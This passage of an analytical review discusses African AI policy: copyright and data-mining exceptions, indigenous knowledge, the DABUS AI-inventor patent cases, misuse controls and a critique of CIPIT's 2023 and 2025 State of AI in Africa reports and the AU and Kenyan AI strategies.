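Okorie explains that developers who want to avoid infringing copyright can use freely available material, collect their own or buy access. Free material is often biased and includes little in African languages, while collecting material or buying access favours companies with money. She therefore doubts that Africa needs stronger intellectual property rights in AI, and would rather use the existing limits and exceptions to those rights. In support, she quotes an Igbo saying that someone who refuses to move should not also refuse to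 get out of the way.

One model is the American doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Okorie also cites a 2022 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court found the country's Copyright Act unconstitutional because it stopped people from making accessible copies for readers with visual disabilities. The court added an exception for such copies. Okorie acknowledges that the ruling concerned only these readers, and letting a company copy millions of works would go much further.

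The British government decided in 2023 not to widen its copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, partly because of fears for the creative industries. Okorie objects that there was no empirical evidence of harm to creators. But she cites no evidence that a wider exception would leave them unharmed, and a writer in a language with few published authors could lose a rare source of income. An exception also cannot supply the text that many African languages lack.

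The editors' summary of Okorie's chapter is more favourable to intellectual property owners than the chapter itself. Okorie concludes that Africa should enable AI development, but "not necessarily" with intellectual property rights. The editors conclude that Africa needs "robust" protection as well as better access to data, and they do not explain the change.

Rens (2025), in *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa*, points out that companies have begun to use trade secret law to conceal their training data, which makes the companies hard to regulate. Okorie proposes that African countries adopt explicit trade secret laws that also state when a company must disclose its secrets to the government.

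### Indigenous knowledge

More access to data is sometimes undesirable. Rutenberg's CIPIT colleagues Angeline Wairegi and Melissa Omino wrote the book's chapter on using AI to collect and preserve indigenous knowledge in Kenya. Communities often pass on this knowledge by word of mouth, with no written record and no clear owner. According to the editors' summary, AI could help preserve the knowledge where its traditional custodians are struggling to do so, but outsiders could also exploit it.

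The editors accept Wairegi and Omino's view that current law is inadequate. Copyright usually depends on an identifiable author and expires after a fixed term, so it is poorly suited to protecting an old herbal remedy. Data protection law protects identifiable individuals and does little for a community as a whole. If a company trained a model on recordings of healers and then sold a product based on their remedies, the healers' community might have no claim under either law.

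The editors therefore recommend that communities control data about their knowledge, have a say in the design of AI systems that use it, and receive compensation when someone uses it commercially. Here, as with health care, consent appears to outweigh the general priority given to access. Compensation will be difficult because several communities may share the same remedy, and once a developer has mixed their recordings with other data, tracing a product back to any one community may be impossible.

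### DABUS and AI inventors

AI also raises the question of inventorship, or who may be named as an inventor on a patent. The answer matters because the right to a patent normally belongs first to the inventor, and anyone else must show how they acquired it.

Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, tested the rule with DABUS, an AI system he had built. He filed patent applications in several countries for a food container based on fractal geometry, naming DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner on the grounds that he owned the machine. In July 2021, South Africa published the patent, the first in the world to name an AI system as the inventor. According to Managing IP's *DABUS*, the country's patent office does not formally examine patents, so someone could still challenge the registration.

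The grant is therefore weak evidence that South African law accepts AI inventors. One TechCentral article argued that the office should have rejected the application, and that it did not have to accept DABUS just because nobody had objected at an earlier, international stage. In another, a patent scholar argued that government policy supported the decision.

Other countries refused. The American patent office pointed out that the law refers to inventors as "himself" and "herself" and treats conceiving an invention as a mental act. The European Patent Office reasoned that a machine has no legal personality and so cannot hold rights. This reasoning also undermines Thaler's claim to own the invention, since DABUS could not pass on a right it never had. An Australian court ruled in his favour, but Webber Wentzel's *Patenting AI inventions* notes that the ruling was overturned on appeal. In Britain,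 according to Creamer Media's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines* (2022), the appeal court said it had to apply the law as it stood and could not debate what the law ought to be. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in December 2023.

Kenya's Industrial Property Act 2001 does not expressly settle whether an AI can be an inventor. CIPIT examined the Act in an unsigned post soon after the South African grant. An application must name the inventor, but the initial check of the paperwork does not seem to depend on whether the inventor is human. The rest of the Act suggests that a machine cannot be an inventor. It defines an inventor as a "person" who devises an invention, and in Kenyan law a person is a human being or a body such as a company. It also lets heirs inherit the right to a patent, which makes little sense for a machine.

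CIPIT concluded that whether an AI system can be an inventor under the Act "depends", partly on the examiner. Its own analysis supports a firmer conclusion, that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Act as written. The argument that the Act calls the inventor "him" is weaker, because South Africa's Act does too and South Africa granted the patent anyway.

Kenya's patent office no longer examines utility models, however, so a utility model application naming an AI system as inventor might still succeed, much as Thaler's patent application did in South Africa.

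Rutenberg is not known to have commented on DABUS. He wrote an earlier chapter with Ncube on intellectual property and new technologies, which, according to Okorie, asked whether the law should exclude AI-generated inventions from patents and whether it should revise the tests for granting them. She does not report an answer. Oriakhogba, Rutenberg's co-editor, had published his own analysis of the case, *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia* (Oriakhogba, 2021), but it can't be taken as Rutenberg's view. Okorie leaves the question of inventorship to legislators and thinks it matters less than whether intellectual property law helps Africans use AI as a tool.

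### Misuse and catastrophic risk

Okorie's chapter also covers the deliberate misuse of AI, including disinformation, "smart" weapons, fast-changing malware and the engineering of lethal pathogens. She worries that published patents could spread dangerous knowledge. South Africa's registrar can refuse an application if the invention might be used illegally, but the applicant can overcome the objection by adding a disclaimer, which would do little to deter a criminal.

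Okorie suggests that patent owners should keep telling the government how they use their inventions after the patent is granted. She also wants Nigeria to monitor exports of AI technology. The country's technology transfer office approves only imports, and a court confirmed in 2018 that its powers do not extend to exports. She proposes that companies notify the office of exports, that the office decide by a deadline, and that its staff be trained to spot possible misuse.

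The two chapters that Rutenberg co-wrote concentrate on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, and do not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or the loss of human control over it. One contributor, Cecil Abungu, studies how developing countries can help govern catastrophic risks from AI, but his chapter, written with Nduta Muhindi, is about lawyers' professional ethics. The editors do not address the larger risks, so it is unclear whether Rutenberg considers them unlikely, less urgent for Africa or outside the book's scope.

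## The State of AI in Africa reports and policy since 2023

CIPIT has published two reviews of AI across Africa, both after Rutenberg stepped down as director. He is not an author of either, and neither contains any comment by him. Angeline Wairegi and Melissa Omino managed the team that wrote *The State of AI in Africa Report 2023* (2023), and Omino was principal investigator for *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025). Rutenberg's name appears only in a footnote to the 2025 report, for a 2022 paper on predicting droughts and floods in the Kenyan counties of Turkana and Wajir, which he wrote with Wairegi and four others. His recent work includes the 2025 chapter on utility models and the programme on AI, climate and land that he is developing at CIFOR-ICRAF.

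Many of the reports' ideas appear in Rutenberg's earlier writing, including the poor fit of imported AI and the shortage of text in African languages. In 2025 CIPIT also asked that communities affected by algorithms have a say in designing them, which fits the stakeholder framework he wrote with Wairegi and Omino. This overlap doesn't show that he influenced the reports, since CIPIT cites other scholars for most of these points. The centre took a different direction on privacy, putting it first in 2023 after the 2020 article he co-wrote had set it aside.

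The closest match is with his late-mover argument. In *The State of AI in Africa*, a policy brief based on the 2023 report, CIPIT argues that Africa's slow adoption of AI gives it "a unique advantage to innovate while regulating". Rutenberg's version depended on learning from the pioneers, which the brief leaves out. Without that step, there is little reason to think that being late makes regulation easier.

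### The 2023 report

The first report came out of a conference on AI in Africa that CIPIT held in 2023. It has no section on method. The policy brief calls it a "survey", but the report is a review of published sources, with no questionnaire or sample. Its four parts cover: privacy and surveillance; infrastructure, skills and data; the use of AI in health, farming, law and creative work; and responsible AI.

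CIPIT argued that most AI systems used in Africa came from abroad and reflected foreign data and values. African organisations could not easily replace them because they lacked the computing power and well-managed data to build their own. Few governments had rules for AI, whether imported or built locally. Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda had national AI strategies, and about 35 countries had data protection laws, but CIPIT considered AI "largely unregulated".

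The material on surveillance is more specific. In 2018 Uganda's president opened a monitoring centre for Kampala that used cameras with facial recognition, and Tanzania installed facial recognition at two international airports. Nigeria's 2018 budget set aside 2.2 billion naira for a "Social Media Mining Suite". These examples are good evidence that governments were buying the tools, but they do not show how often the police used them or how many people the cameras misidentified.

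Much of the rest of that part has little to do with AI. CIPIT describes two large data breaches in South Africa. Insiders at Postbank copied a master key, and the bank had to replace about 12 million cards. A fraudster posing as a client of Experian, a credit reporting company, obtained data on 24 million people. Better security might have prevented both breaches, but an AI law would not have.

In the report, CIPIT also warns that unregulated AI could lead to "destruction and global decline". This goes further than anything in the chapters Rutenberg co-wrote for the 2023 book. But CIPIT supports the warning only with a 2019 company blog post and does not explain how such a decline would happen.

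CIPIT recommended clear limits on surveillance, more investment in local data and skills, and an "African AI" suited to the continent's needs. It told African countries to stop "copying and pasting" techniques from the global North. Yet elsewhere in the report it said they needed strategies similar to those of China, the United States and the European Union. It also took its advice on how governments should support responsible AI from the 2020 edition of the Oxford Insights readiness index, for which Rutenberg had written a year earlier. The 2023 book's editors were similarly inconsistent.

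The policy brief has more detailed recommendations. CIPIT wanted surveillance to be legal, necessary and proportionate, and governments to enforce the data protection laws they already had. It proposed a handbook to teach policymakers about AI. It also said that anyone gathering data to develop AI should get people's explicit consent.

That last rule is stricter than most data protection laws, which also accept other grounds, such as a legal duty or the public interest. It would be hard to combine with the brief's advice that governments digitise sectors such as health and make the data accessible to developers. A hospital with 20 years of paper records, for example, could not trace every patient to ask permission.

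### The figure of 2,400 AI organisations

In 2023 CIPIT put the number of AI organisations in Africa at more than 2,400, without giving a source. The figure probably comes from a 2022 report by AI Media Group, a South African company that also runs AI Expo Africa, a large trade show. Faustine Ngila reported in Quartz that the group had found over 2,400 companies that "list AI as a specialty". Of these, 41% were start-ups with fewer than ten employees.

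According to AI Expo Africa (2022), the group wrote the report because almost no data existed on the region as a whole. That gap was real, but the group also sells trade shows and magazines to the industry, so it benefits if the industry looks large.

Listing AI as a specialty is an easy test to pass, since a consultancy can do it without having built anything. Others who repeated the number have also described the companies in stronger terms. *AI Startups Mapping in Africa* refers to over 2,400 companies "specializing in AI", and CIPIT calls them "AI organisations".

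TechCabal, an African technology publication, used a stricter definition, under which AI must be the main way a company creates value. It reviewed 207 AI start-ups operating in 2025, compared with 104 in 2022, using a dataset compiled by the researcher Chinasa Okolo. The count covers only start-ups and omits some, including InstaDeep, one of the best known, so it does not correct the 2,400 figure. But it suggests that far fewer than 2,400 companies have AI at the centre of their business. In 2025 CIPIT repeated the old figure and added that Nigeria alone had over 400 "AI-related" start-ups, almost twice TechCabal's total for the continent.

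### The 2025 report

The second report does describe its method. CIPIT reviewed government documents, national strategies, academic work, reports by development organisations and news coverage, and compared the results with those of 2023. CIPIT calls the review systematic but does not explain how it searched for sources or chose which to include.

The report again has four parts. The main change is in the first, which now covers data centres, open data and indigenous knowledge as well as privacy.

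| | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a data protection law | 33 in one passage, 35 in another | 40 |
| Countries with a national AI strategy | 3 | 16 |
| African Union AI strategy | In preparation | Endorsed in July 2024 |
| Countries with an AI statute | None | None |
| Data centres | No count | More than 140 |

The number of AI strategies has grown by more than differences in counting could explain, though the exact count depends on what qualifies as a strategy. For example, Ngila says Kenya had a national AI strategy in 2019, while CIPIT dates it to 2025.

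#### Data centres

CIPIT presents data centres as the basis for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control without depending on foreign companies. Most of the 140 data centres are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. The report focuses most on a US$1 billion project in Kenya that Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2024. The project includes a data centre running on geothermal power. CIPIT relies on coverage of the announcement and does not report how much the companies had built a year later.

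A data centre in Africa may be under foreign control. According to CIPIT, the American company Equinix owns MainOne, which runs centres in Nigeria, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, and Huawei maintains the centre that holds the Senegalese government's data. Local storage can still make services faster and make it easier for a national court to reach the data, but the foreign owner may decide what the service costs and who can use it.

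The number of centres is also a poor measure of AI capacity. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which an ordinary data centre does not have. CIPIT describes Cassava Technologies' planned South African facility, which will have Nvidia chips, as the continent's first "AI factory". If so, the other centres were mostly built for different work.

#### African-language datasets

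The evidence of progress is better for language data, because anyone can inspect the results. Kencorpus, a collection in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya, contains 5.6 million words of text and about 177 hours of speech. Masakhane, the volunteer project that the 2020 article praised, has released over 400 models and 20 datasets. Lelapa AI, a South African company, has built a small language model for languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu.

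These collections are still tiny compared with the trillions of words used to train the largest commercial models. Kencorpus is more useful for testing an existing model or adapting it to Luhya than for training one from scratch.

Open datasets also expose communities to the exploitation that Wairegi and Omino warned of in the 2023 book, since a foreign company can build a product from volunteers' recordings and owe them nothing. CIPIT recommends the Noodl licence, which is meant to let communities keep ownership of their data and control how others use it, and calls it "a critical solution". But CIPIT isn't an independent judge of the licence, because Omino, who led the report, helped write the licensing project's account of the problem, along with Chijioke Okorie, who wrote the book's chapter on copyright. CIPIT also gives no example of a community that has earned money or stopped a misuse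 through the licence.

#### Uneven capacity and weak enforcement

CIPIT found that Eastern and Southern Africa had the most mature AI sectors and that Central Africa was furthest behind, held back by power shortages, poor connectivity and political instability. These obstacles are plausible, but the report discusses only one Central African country, Cameroon, and its main evidence there is a three-day AI event in Yaoundé. The team also worked mostly from English-language sources, so it may have missed some activity in a region where French is an official language in many countries.

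Enforcement was weak even where laws existed. Security forces in Uganda and Zimbabwe used facial recognition, often without a judge's approval. Only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014. Kenya's open data portal, one of the first in Africa, had become inactive for lack of money and institutional support, though the government planned to revive it.

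These examples support CIPIT's view that passing a law or launching a portal is the easier part. They do not show whether enforcement has improved since 2023, because CIPIT gives no figures for investigations or fines, and its source on facial recognition dates from 2022.

The centre made seven recommendations:

- put the African Union's 2022 data policy framework into national law
- pay for open local datasets
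- make AI part of wider development plans
- build smaller, regional data centres that run on renewable energy
- turn ethical principles into working rules
- expand AI education
- extend affordable internet access

The most useful detail is in the fifth, where CIPIT wants national regulators to have the power to audit AI that governments use in policing, education and health care. An audit would show, for example, how often a system is wrong and for whom, which neither report can. CIPIT does not estimate what any of the seven would cost or say which should come first, although few governments could afford them all at once.

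### What a review of published sources can show

The two reports are useful as catalogues of which countries have AI strategies, what the main language projects are and where to find the documents. A small team could not have visited 54 countries to collect the same information.

However, a review of this kind depends on the reliability of its sources, and errors can build up. In 2023 CIPIT wrote that 45% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had mobile phones in 2018, but in 2025 it gave the same figure as the share with smartphones. It also described InstaDeep as Nigerian, though AI Expo Africa and Ngila both identify it as Tunisian. It cited an article from May 2022 for the amount that African technology companies were raising "by 2025".

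The larger limitation is that published sources mostly describe what an AI product is supposed to do. Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan company, uses AI to decide which small farmers should get loans for seed and other supplies. CIPIT reports that Apollo's customers have yields about 2.5 times the national average. But the company chooses farmers it expects to repay, and the loans buy them better supplies. Their yields might have been just as high if a loan officer had made the decisions. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparing similar farmers whose applications were assessed in different ways.

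For the same reason, the reports cannot support claims about proportions. CIPIT concludes that most projects to build skills and infrastructure originate with African start-ups, research hubs and universities, but it does not count the projects, and those that get into such reports are the ones with websites and press coverage.

### The continental and Kenyan strategies

Governments had adopted many more documents on AI by 2025. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. According to CIPIT, the strategy calls for African control over the design and use of AI, attention to human rights and vulnerable communities, and investment in data, skills and start-ups. It runs from 2025 to 2030, starting with research, public engagement and fundraising, then moving to policy and monitoring. The Union had given technical help to 22 of the 35 interested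 countries.

Kenya launched its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. The government plans to set up national AI research centres and work with private companies. Its priorities include health care, farming, education and small businesses. It also promises a "local first" approach that uses Kenyan data to serve and protect Kenyans.

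CIPIT regards the two strategies as aligned. Their general aims are similar, but they may conflict over data. The African Union wants data to move more easily between African countries, while Kenya emphasises national control. A developer making a Swahili speech tool would want recordings from both Kenya and Tanzania, and would struggle if each country required its recordings to stay within its borders. Small countries would suffer most because they have the least data.

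Both strategies match much of what Rutenberg and his co-editors asked for in 2023. The continental strategy serves Agenda 2063, as the editors wanted, and both strategies put local needs first. It is harder to tell whether they meet the demand for open consultation. CIPIT does not describe who took part in drafting the Kenyan strategy or what their input changed.

The greater difference is that the editors were writing about law, and neither strategy is one. The table shows whom the main documents bind.

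| Document | Date | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | 2014 | Countries that have ratified it |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | 2019 | Organisations that handle personal data |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 2021 | Nobody, though 46 African states adopted it |
| African Union AI strategy | 2024 | Nobody, since each member decides how to apply it |
| Kenya's AI strategy | 2025 | No company, since it is a government plan |
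| Africa Declaration on AI, signed in Kigali | 2025 | Nobody, since its commitments are political |

When CIPIT finished its report in mid-2025, no African country had passed a dedicated AI law. An AI strategy can direct public money and prepare the way for legislation, but it gives no rights to a patient whose tuberculosis an AI system has missed. The strategies may also not be thorough, since Oxford Insights found that few in sub-Saharan Africa explain in detail how to assess risks.

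Existing law can deal with some of the harms. In January 2025 a South African High Court strongly criticised lawyers in the Mavundla case for citing judgments that did not exist, which a tool such as ChatGPT may have invented. The court did not need an AI statute, because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead it. This supports Gitau and Kitonga's view that existing rules are often sufficient. But a patient usually cannot check a diagnosis the way a judge can look up a case.

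Kenya's judiciary was also preparing its own rules. In 2025 it was inviting public comments on a framework for using AI in its work, a process close to the consultation the book's editors had in mind. Tanzania's courts were already using AI to transcribe hearings in Swahili and English, so that judges no longer had to write everything down by hand.
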